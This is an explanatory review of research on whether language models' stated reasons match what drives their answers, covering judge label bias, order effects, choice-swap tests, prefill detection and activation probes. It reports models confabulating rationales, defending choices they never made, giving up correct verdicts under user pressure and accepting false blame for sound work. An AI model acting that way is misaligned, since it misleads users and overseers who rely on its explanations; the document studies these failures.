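|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

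When the labels were flipped, every judge still chose summary 1 at least 750 times. If the judges simply favoured any summary with the language-model label, as the blind and truth columns alone would suggest, they should have switched to summary 2. The presence of labels clearly changed the verdicts, but which summary had which label mattered much less. It isn't clear why, though Tapwal and colleagues randomised the order of presentation, so a preference for the summary shown first shouldn't explain it.

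Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time when the true and flipped labels came in separate prompts. Yet in the reveal-after condition, where the correct labels followed the flipped ones, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr 82%. The models may have responded to the correction as they would to a user's objection.

### A new rationale for the same verdict

A label can also change a judge's reasons without changing its verdict. To measure this, Tapwal and colleagues took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with and without labels. They turned each rationale into a vector that represents its meaning, and computed

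drift = (1 − cos θ) / 2,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Identical rationales score 0 and opposite ones score 1. The average was between about 0.75 and 0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues read as substantial rewriting.

That reading is doubtful. By the formula, a drift of 0.78 means a cosine of −0.56, so the two rationales would point in largely opposite directions, which would be strange for explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. In a separate test with padded summaries, the ordinary prompt produced a drift of only 0.14 to 0.18, so the higher figures may be on a different scale. Drift was also about as high with placebo labels as with the others, so it may show only that the judges reword their explanations when the prompt changes.

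A second measure tests whether the rationale moves towards the label. It scores 1 if the rationale's vector is closer to a description of what the labels favour, 0 if it is closer to the opposite description, and 0.5 if the two are equally close. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35 and the others at most 0.10. All of these scores are below 0.5, so on average no model's rationales leaned towards the labels. This experiment is better evidence that labels can change verdicts than that rationales change to fit the labels.

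### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also tested Proof-Before-Preference, a protocol meant to stop judges from fitting reasons to a verdict. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, without giving a verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, which it can't revise, and the totals determine the verdict.

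Under this protocol, the judges declared a tie in 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons, and adding labels barely changed that rate. The remaining verdicts split about evenly. In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, they never declared a tie, though the prompt allowed it.

For these summaries a tie was usually the right verdict, so this is a real improvement. But a judge that almost always declares a tie will resist any label, even when one summary is much better. The test needed pairs with a known winner to rule this out. Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

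A simpler prompt, which told the judges to consider the same four criteria before deciding, didn't stop the truth labels from influencing them. They declared ties in 71% to 84% of the blind comparisons but in only 8% to 22% when they saw the truth labels. However, the printed version of this prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have reasoned first.

The cue may influence even fixed notes, because the judge could see the labels while writing them. An experimenter could avoid this by having the judge write notes on each of the two conflicting answers in a separate prompt, so that neither answer comes first until the notes are final.

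### Asking the same comparison both ways

One objection to the cue test is that telling a judge that a text dates from 1950 invites it to use that information. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided this by adding no cue. They asked ordinary yes/no comparison questions in both directions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one answer should be yes.

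One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

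The experiment covered 4,834 such pairs, on subjects from the length of films to the dates of people's deaths, with ten answers to each question. To count a pair as unfaithful, Arcuschin and colleagues required three things:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on had the answer it leaned away from.

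These conditions exclude most cases in which a model is simply ignorant and guesses.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
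| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Reasoning models generally did better, but newer models didn't always. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had four times its predecessor's rate of post hoc rationalization, at similar accuracy. More reasoning didn't always help either. With the smaller reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes made up reasons to answer yes or no.

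Readers should treat the lowest rates as close to zero, not as precise measurements. One researcher judged that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which is higher than the best models' rates. When the team collected 100 answers to each question from the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

The main rival explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls. A model might recall one release date for a film when the question mentions it first and another when it comes second, then reason honestly from each. In the median model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in 52% of the unfaithful pairs, so this could explain many of them. It can't explain the 18% in which only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs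 of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but they say they haven't settled which caused which.

### When reversing the order reverses the praise

The strongest models of 2026 can do something similar when they compare two texts. Ebadian and colleagues had models choose between a sound research design and a copy with a planted flaw. In one case, the flawed design left certain failures out of its win-rate calculation. When the sound design came first, a model wrote that leaving out the failures "raises a red flag". When the order was reversed, the model wrote that the same omission solved the problem "perfectly" because it isolated the effect under study.

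Neither design had changed, and the prompt asked for the reasoning before the choice. The rationale could therefore reverse even though it was written first. Writing the reasons first may even have helped to produce the wrong verdict, if the model chose the flawed design because it had just described the omission as a strength. In that case, the order of the designs would have affected the reasons, and the reasons would have affected the choice.

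A single reversal could also be chance, since each order ran only once. Only repeated runs could show that the model praises the omission more often in one order than in the other.

Models can still give substantive reasons when their choices reverse in this way. Across 19 models, there were 8,781 cases in which a model chose the sound design in only one order. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared the reasoning from that order with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of the cases, the reasoning identified the flaw and why it mattered, and in all but eight of the rest it at least criticised the right part of the flawed design. Two other models rechecked a sample and mostly agreed. The check didn't cover the reasoning behind the wrong choices, so it can't show how often a model praised in one order what it had criticised in the other.

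### What silence about order leaves open

In all those cases the verdict depended on order, yet the rationale usually cited a real flaw. The flaw and the order could both have influenced the choice. Suppose that the flaw adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the unflawed design, and that coming first adds 1 while coming second subtracts 1. The model then chooses the unflawed design 86% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. Without the flaw, whichever design came first would win 73% of the time. A rationale that cites the flaw when the unflawed design comes first therefore describes a real influence, which raised the rate from 73% to 86%, but omits the larger influence of position.

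When the order of the answers affected the verdict, a rationale that doesn't mention order is incomplete, but it may still be partly right. The model can hold information about the influence that its rationale omits, since *Will the Judge Flip?* could use a judge's internal activity in one order to predict whether reversing the order would change its verdict.

Removing a reason to see whether the verdict changes can also make a real reason look irrelevant, because another reason may be enough to produce the same verdict. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, where the true reasons are known exactly. In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which was enough for a refusal. A model explained that the assets were too high. This was true, but the family would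 still be refused because of the home if it reduced its assets. In six of the seven rule systems, removing any one reason left the decision unchanged in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons.

A judge may reject an answer that contains both a wrong date and a wrong sum. If an experimenter corrects only the date and the verdict stays the same, the date may seem to have had no influence, although that error would have been enough by itself for the judge to reject the answer. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the information behind one reasoning step at a time in their medical questions, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Some of the other steps probably had no influence, but others may have been redundant, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis. Removing the clues together as well as one at a time would help to distinguish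 redundant reasons from those that had no influence.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that written reasoning left the answer unchanged mostly when the model already had a strong view, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when its view was weak. A judge with a strong view may therefore give accurate reasons that it did not need to reach its choice. Unfaithful reasoning may be more likely when a model judges between its own conflicting answers, because it often has a weak view on questions it answers differently from one run to the next.

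## How to test whether a model notices that its choice was swapped

A cue test can show that a judge's rationale leaves something out, but the judge is still explaining a verdict it gave. Johansson and colleagues used a card trick with photographs of faces to make people explain a choice they hadn't made. An experimenter can try the same on a language model by telling it that it chose the answer it rejected. If the model agrees and gives reasons, those reasons can't have produced its original verdict, which favored the other answer.

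### The procedure

A swap test on a judge has four steps:

1. Show the judge two answers and record its verdict and reasons.
2. In the next message, calmly credit the judge with the opposite verdict and ask what makes that answer better.
3. Record whether the judge objects or defends the answer it rejected.
4. Repeat the test on the same pairs with the correct verdict, and again with the correct verdict and open pressure to change it.

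Suppose a judge has picked Venice over Vladivostok as the more northerly city. The false attribution is "So you preferred Vladivostok. What makes it the better answer?" One control only replaces "Vladivostok" with "Venice" in that message. In the other control, the user correctly says that the judge preferred Venice, but adds that Vladivostok is much better and that the judge should reconsider.

The calm control is necessary because some judges change their verdict whenever anyone asks again. Let a be the share of pairs on which the judge defends the rejected answer after a false attribution, and c the share on which it moves to that answer after a correct one. Then

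effect of the false attribution = a − c.

If a is 12% and c is 10%, the judge is unstable but hardly suggestible. If c is 1% instead, the false attribution accounts for most of the 12%.

The control with pressure helps explain why a judge gives way. If a judge corrects a calmly stated false claim about its earlier verdict but drops that verdict under pressure, it hasn't lost track of what it chose, because it could evidently find the verdict in the conversation.

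### Annotators who defended the wrong response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu first tried the swap on people. Companies train models on human choices between AI responses, and Wu wanted to know whether the people who make these choices would notice if one was misreported to them. Fifty online workers each read 20 short conversations, each with two possible AI responses, and picked the better response. After ten of these choices, they had to write a justification on a new page. The page showed only one response, under a heading that said they had selected it. Four times out of ten, it was the response they had rejected. Neither response was identified by a letter, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the swap.

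They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, compared with 13% noticed immediately in the original face experiment. Of the 50 participants, 39 let all four swaps pass. Wu then had language models sort the justifications by which response they fitted, and checked the results by hand:

| Justification | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this is the wrong response | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the response the participant chose | 69 | 34.5% |
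| Fits the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications that fitted the response shown on the page are clear cases of confabulation. One participant had picked a response that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

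The 69 justifications that fitted the original choice need a different explanation. Some participants may have remembered their reasons and typed them without reading the page closely, so they missed the swap but answered truthfully. Others may have noticed the swap and not mentioned it. Overall, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

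Many participants probably had little preference to defend. They agreed with earlier annotators' labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, to see whether they noticed swaps they didn't report. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs and sometimes had to justify the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Their pupils widened more after swaps, including unreported ones, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed more than they said. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people in such experiments mostly detect the swap but hesitate to mention it.

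That conclusion may go too far. A wider pupil shows that the person processed the mismatch at some level, but they may still not have been aware of it. Some comparisons also involved few people, with only 11 participants in the first experiment having usable data for unreported swaps. Still, the experiments show that failing to report a swap is weak evidence of failing to notice it, and the same caution applies to a model that goes along with a false attribution.

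### Fifteen judges

Wu then ran the swap test on 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 200 pairs of responses. The pairs came from a public dataset, so the models weren't choosing between their own conflicting answers. Wu kept each judge's verdict and reasons in the conversation but removed the reasoning models' chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the judges, classified each reply as an objection, an acceptance or unclear.

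Nine of the 15 judges accepted at most 1.5% of the false attributions. The other six accepted between 4.1% and 33.0%.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions, but Wu also prints a case in which it reversed itself. The model had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu told it that it had chosen A, it wrote that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant" and that B contained "an unnecessary and confusing tangent". A reader who saw only the second rationale would have no reason to doubt it. However, the reply opened with "Choice: A", the same format as the original verdict, so the model may have judged the pair again instead of describing its earlier choice.

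In another condition, the judge's first turn contained only the letter of its choice, with no reasons. Acceptance of the swapped choice rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six models caught nearly every swap with or without their earlier reasons. Most of the judges did not show DeepSeek-R1's surge, although the abstract of *Aligning to Illusions* describes a rise from near zero to over 50% as if it were the general result.

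Wu suggests that some models check the user's claim against their earlier reasons, while others reread the two responses. The bare-letter condition can't show that any model reread the responses, because a model can catch the mistake just by comparing the letter in the transcript with the letter in the user's message. The models that accepted the false attribution had the same letter available, but they may have given less weight to a choice that came without reasons.

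Wu also reports that judges accepted more false attributions when their preference was weak, but the measure of strength is poor. A preference counted as strong if the judge agreed with the dataset's human label and as weak if it didn't. The dataset's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, so a judge could easily have a firm preference that went against the label.

### Pressure without a false record

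Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly told judges which response they had chosen but said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider, the median judge gave up its choice on 91.4% of the pairs. This figure covers 13 judges and excludes two others because a coding error had mixed false attributions into their pressure condition. Most of the 13 had corrected nearly all the false attributions made without pressure, so they could identify their earlier choice but still gave it up.

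Deferring to the user is easier to defend on questions of taste than on a factual question like the one about Venice and Vladivostok. When a user says that one response is much better, the judge gains evidence about which response is more useful to that user. The pressure condition therefore measures deference, and some of that deference is reasonable.

More recent models differ widely when someone falsely blames them. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 models correct finished work, or had them complete it, and then blamed that work for a later problem. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's valid security certificate for a fault. The files contained evidence supporting the existing setup, but the model could not check the accusation directly. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in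 41.0% and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 68.7%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with Wu's 91.4%, because some of the accusations were mild and the agents couldn't check them by reading a transcript, as a judge in a swap test can. But the experiment shows a weakness in scoring a swap test only by what the model writes. Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, more than three times as often as it accepted blame. A swap test should therefore also record which answer the judge ends up using, since a judge might object to the false attribution and still switch.

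### Changing words while the model writes

An experimenter can also tamper with a model's output. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models of up to 72 billion parameters answer 100 easy factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model wrote its next word. Each model answered every question with 101 different replacements (100 words and the phrase "Mandela effect"), for a total of 10,100 trials. Nobody asked the models whether they had noticed anything. Three of the 19 models also served as the jury that classified the replies.

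Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of replies overall, and at most 1.3% for any one model, said that a word had been replaced. Even these rates may be too high, because one of the replies counted said the replacement was in the user's question. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word, though 12% to 48% still contained the right answer.

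Some models explained the odd word as if they had written it themselves. Gemma 3 27B commented on the stray "scarf" in its answer and added, "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5 72B apologised for the word "rowboat", called it "my mistake" and said what it had meant to write instead. These replies resemble confabulation because they give a reason for something the model never did.

Cetoli also measured how surprising the text was to each model, with the usual formula

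surprisal = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token it then wrote. Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in an untouched answer for all 19 models. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registered the interference. But a stray "scarf" would make the next few words harder to predict in anybody's text, so the rise doesn't show that a model could tell tampering from a badly written sentence.

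The 0.1% figure also depends partly on what the benchmark counts. It is reasonable to take a stray word for a typing error, and the models had little reason to suspect that someone was editing their text. The software also kept replacing words while the models tried to comment on the problem. A useful control would put the same odd words in a user's message and count how often the model remarks on them. The benchmark left out the largest models because they don't fit on the single graphics card that Cetoli used.

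People can miss a changed word in their own speech too. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one’s own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, had people name the colours of printed words while wearing headphones that blocked the sound of their voice. At chosen moments, participants said one colour but heard a recording of themselves saying another. When the recording was well timed, they missed more than two thirds of the swaps and often took the inserted word for their own. The swap was subtler than Cetoli's, since the Swedish words for green and grey, "grön" and "grå", sound similar.

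### Putting another answer in the model's earlier turn

In Wu's test, the transcript contradicts the user. An experimenter can remove that contradiction by editing the transcript so that the model's turn contains the answer it would normally reject.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only those it answered the same way all seven times. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test, between 346 and 673 questions each. This selection makes the result easier to interpret than Wu's, because a model that changes its answer on one of these questions is unlikely to have been undecided.

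Wang and colleagues inserted text that favoured the other option in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the first words of its reply, or a complete earlier answer. After a complete answer, the user asked for one final choice. The experimenters recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. They then asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from somewhere else, and measured

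balanced accuracy = (share of inserted texts flagged + share of genuine texts not flagged) / 2.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and none of its genuine texts. Its balanced accuracy was therefore between 55% and 68%, where chance is 50%. With the most helpful prompting, it flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the lower figures understate what it could detect.

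Flagging an insertion and returning to the usual answer often came apart. These are the rates for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference:

| Place of the insertion | Returned to usual answer, didn't flag | Flagged, but kept the inserted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the reply | 12% | 28% |
| Complete earlier answer | 28% | 4% |

In 28% of the tests with a complete earlier answer, the model returned to its usual answer, such as preferring indie games, but then maintained that it had written everything in the transcript, including the praise of blockbusters. The simplest explanation is that it answered the question again and reached its usual preference, which it could do without noticing that its turn had been changed. An experimenter who counted every return to the usual answer as detection would therefore record far more detections than the model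 reported. Across all the models, balanced accuracy and the rate of returning to the usual answer were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

Models rarely mention, without being asked, that a turn isn't theirs. When Wang and colleagues had models continue conversations that contained a replaced turn, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

Reasoning models don't reliably detect changes to their own chains of thought either. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) edited the first half of a chain of thought in half of its examples and had the model finish it. Accuracy at telling edited from unedited chains was at best modestly above chance and often below it.

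### What a judge needs in order to pass

A judge can pass Wu's main test by reading the transcript, which shows that it chose B, while the user's message says it chose A. Language models are very good at finding such details. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a prompt stated the model's "secret choice" in a game, and two models later recovered it in all 160 cases.

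The participants in the face experiment had no transcript, and Wu's annotators saw only the swapped response. The annotators' 91% and the best judges' 1.5% therefore don't show that models are better than people at recognizing their own choices. A fairer comparison would give people a written list of their choices before the swap, and most would presumably do very well.

The reverse comparison tests a model without its transcript. In a fresh conversation, the model can reject a false claim about its earlier verdict only by judging the pair again and finding that it prefers the other answer. Another model with similar preferences could do this equally well. Researchers would need experiments that alter a model's internal activity to find out whether anything beyond the words of the transcript helps it recognise its choice.

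### Separating blindness, politeness and a new judgment

A judge that defends the answer it didn't choose may not have noticed the swap. It may also have noticed but complied with the request anyway, or judged the pair again and changed its preference. To test which happened, an experimenter can copy the conversation at the swap and ask a different question in each copy, so that no question affects the reply to another.

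| Explanation | How to continue the copy | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge didn't notice | Keep the false attribution, but ask which answer it chose | It names the answer it rejected |
| It noticed but complied | Ask the same question | It names the answer it chose |
| It judged the pair again | Remove the attribution and ask for a new verdict | It often picks the answer it rejected |

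There is good reason to suspect compliance, because "What makes Vladivostok the better answer?" is a request for help that contains a false premise, and models often leave such premises uncorrected. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, presented first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they stood alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the claims it had corrected alone went uncorrected in a task. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so the rates of uncorrected claims are probably higher than an ordinary request for reasons would produce.

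*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a similar gap in several languages. Models object to a false statement less often when a user wants information than when the user asks them to verify it. They also object less often when the statement is credited to a textbook than when it is credited to a friend. In a swap test, models might therefore accept a false record more often if it appeared to come from an official log than if a user mentioned it in passing. Similarly, people in choice-blindness experiments noticed fewer swaps when the experimenter seemed competent.

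To test for a new judgment, the experimenter needs a better measure of preference strength than agreement with a human label. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked each question 50 or 100 times before applying any pressure and calculated the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and one that says Venice 60% of the time and Vladivostok 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits. They then suggested a different answer to the model. On economics questions, seven models switched to it 10.1% of the time on average when their entropy was zero and 37.6% when it was higher. On medical diagnoses the gap was smaller, at 29.0% against 39.6%.

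The same measure would make a swap test much more informative. When a judge gives the same verdict on a pair in all 100 runs, a new judgment should almost always match it, so if the judge defends the other answer after a swap, the false attribution must have caused it. When the verdicts split 60 to 40, a new judgment would often favor the other answer even without a false attribution. Conflicting answers to one question are likely to produce many pairs with split verdicts, and a swap test on them would overstate blindness unless the experimenter subtracted the rate measured in the copy without an attribution.

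Judges that pass need another control. The experimenter can show the judge the same transcript, presented as another model's conversation, and ask whether the user has described the verdict correctly. If the judge catches the error equally often, reading the transcript is enough to explain its success in the original test. It could also catch the error more or less often when the conversation is its own. Models in Kumaran's experiment favored an answer only when it appeared to be their own, which might make a judge more likely to defend its real verdict. But models also tend to overlook errors in their own turns, which could have the opposite effect.

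The wording of the two versions has to match closely. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and repeated it as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In most of their 12 settings, the model then explicitly rejected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. But the versions with an outside source contained the claim twice and the baseline only once, so some of the increase may come from repetition. They also found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. A judge in a swap test could similarly give reasons for the answer it had really chosen without mentioning the swap. As with Wu's annotators, the experimenter would have to check which answer the reasons fit.

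## How to check whether a choice or a reason existed before the explanation

In a swap test, researchers ask a model to explain a choice it didn't make. Even when the model did give the answer, asking why assumes that it had made a choice, for some reason, before it started to explain, and sometimes it hadn't.

### A secret number that no run had chosen

In the guessing game from Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the experimenter showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models named one, but their answers were spread across all ten.

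The text was the same in every run, so the model's internal state was too, and no run could have had a secret choice of its own. If one run later answers 3 and another answers 7, the difference must have arisen when the software drew the answer at random. The model might have leaned towards 7 before the question, but it would have done so in every run. A reasoning model could be an exception if it wrote a number in a hidden chain of thought that stayed in its context, because the text would then differ between runs.

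When the prompt stated "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, Shkolnikov had software pick an option at random and left it in the transcript, and the models' later preference matched it about 99% of the time. So the models could keep to a choice once the text contained one.

Once the transcript contained a choice, the models' explanations matched it. When the prompt also gave a reason for the choice, that the option was even-numbered, the models repeated it. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice or reason as evidence that it existed earlier.

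### What a model can say about why it gave an answer

Suppose a model gives Venice a 60% chance and Vladivostok 40%, the software draws Vladivostok, and the user asks why. What the model learned about the two cities explains why Vladivostok had a 40% chance. Only the random draw explains why this run produced Vladivostok when another produced Venice. A reply about Vladivostok's freezing harbour may help to explain the 40%, but it can't explain the difference between the runs.

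The same goes for a verdict between the two answers, since the software samples that too and can pick the verdict the model gave a lower probability. In another experiment, Shkolnikov asked the models yes/no questions about an equipment log, and they sometimes gave a false answer after assigning the true one a higher probability. The sampling settings usually ruled out the less likely answer. They left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one sampled answer in five was false. A model acting as judge will probably defend its verdict even when that verdict was the less likely one, since the models' explanations closely followed whatever choice was in the transcript.

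If a judge gives its verdict before its reasons, an experimenter can read the probabilities of the two verdicts before the software randomly draws one. A probability of 95% means that the judge strongly favoured one answer before it wrote any reasons, while 55% means that the verdict depended mostly on chance. If the judge reasons first, the software makes many random draws before the verdict, so the experimenter has to estimate the probabilities from many complete runs.

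### Favourite animals

A model with no record of making a choice might still be able to predict its own behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2025) tested this in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*. He used a question of taste, because a model can predict its answer to a factual question just by knowing the fact. He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal in ten fresh conversations each, and they chose the octopus 37 times out of 40.

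He then started three new conversations with each model and asked for its second-favourite animal first. The models chose the octopus again, in 11 of 12 conversations. When he asked for their favourite next, they chose crows, ravens or the crow family in 8 of the 12.

In ten of these conversations, the octopus was the model's second favourite animal and another animal was its favourite. In each, Schwitzgebel asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite first, and the model answered no or probably not. He also asked how often the model would name the octopus as its favourite. Grok and ChatGPT estimated 0% or close to it, and Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, though all three had named it ten times out of ten. Gemini, which had named it seven times, estimated 0% in one conversation and 30% in another. ChatGPT and Grok made the same mistake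 about mint chocolate chip ice cream.

These are small numbers, and the true rates may be lower. Schwitzgebel mentions a larger test of 22 models in which the octopus was the most common answer, but at only 37%. A lower true rate would make an estimate of 25% more reasonable, but Grok's claim that it would choose the crow every time is harder to defend.

The models may have inferred their answers from the transcript, in which the octopus came second. A speaker with a fixed ranking would have put it second whichever question came first. That inference would be sensible about most people, but it was wrong about these models.

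One reply is that the models made no mistake, because each conversation creates a different speaker. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that the "you" in a conversation may be the thread itself. In that case, asking for a second favourite first might create a speaker who really likes crows best. Schwitzgebel answers that the denial is inaccurate either way. If the speaker existed before the first question, it would have named the octopus when asked for its favourite. If it didn't, it should have said that a different first question would have produced a speaker who likes octopuses best.

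An experimenter can avoid the dispute by asking the model to predict how it usually answers when the question opens a new conversation. This test would also work well for a judge. After the judge picks Vladivostok, the experimenter asks which answer it would pick in a fresh prompt with the order reversed, then runs that prompt many times. If the judge predicts Vladivostok but usually picks Venice, it has underestimated how much its verdict depends on order.

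### Explaining an error after learning the answer

An explanation can also be accurate without drawing on anything from the time of the choice. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six models, with 23% of matches correct compared with 33% for guessing, and the highest average stated confidence, at 88%.

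Lee then revealed the ages and asked the models what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. This was probably right, since it had credited the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions without special framing. But anyone who saw its guesses next to the true ages could have said the same. Lee counted these explanations by searching for words that begin with "stereotyp", a method that can't distinguish a real diagnosis from a stock apology. The explanations couldn't have improved the model's other guesses, because every session started afresh.

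### Looking for the answer before the reasoning

To find out whether an answer existed before the explanation, researchers can look for it inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a prediction:

P(final answer is yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

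Here h is the activation at the last token before the reasoning begins. The weights w and the constant b are trained on examples where the model's final answer is known. If the probe can predict the model's answers to new questions, the activation contained information about the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

The model may not use that information, though. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a probe could tell whether a model's arithmetic reasoning was correct, but pushing the model's activations in the "correct" direction didn't consistently improve it. Pushing activations like this is called steering. The experimenter takes the average activation for examples that ended in yes, subtracts the average for those that ended in no, and adds a multiple α of the difference while the model runs:

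h′ = h + α(μ_yes − μ_no).

If this changes the answer much more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the direction influences the answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applies both methods to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions. The table gives the range of the probes' AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) and how written reasoning changed the largest model's accuracy.

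| Task | AUROC before reasoning, five models | Gemma 2 9B without reasoning | Gemma 2 9B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Plausibility of sports claims | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most. The model seems to have worked out many of those answers while writing. On anachronisms and social behaviour, the probes could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote its reasoning, and the reasoning made little difference to the model's accuracy.

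Steering along the probe's direction often reversed correct answers, and it always did so more often than steering in an unrelated direction. But strong steering in an unrelated direction still changed about half of the answers, as would be expected if the model were guessing between two options.

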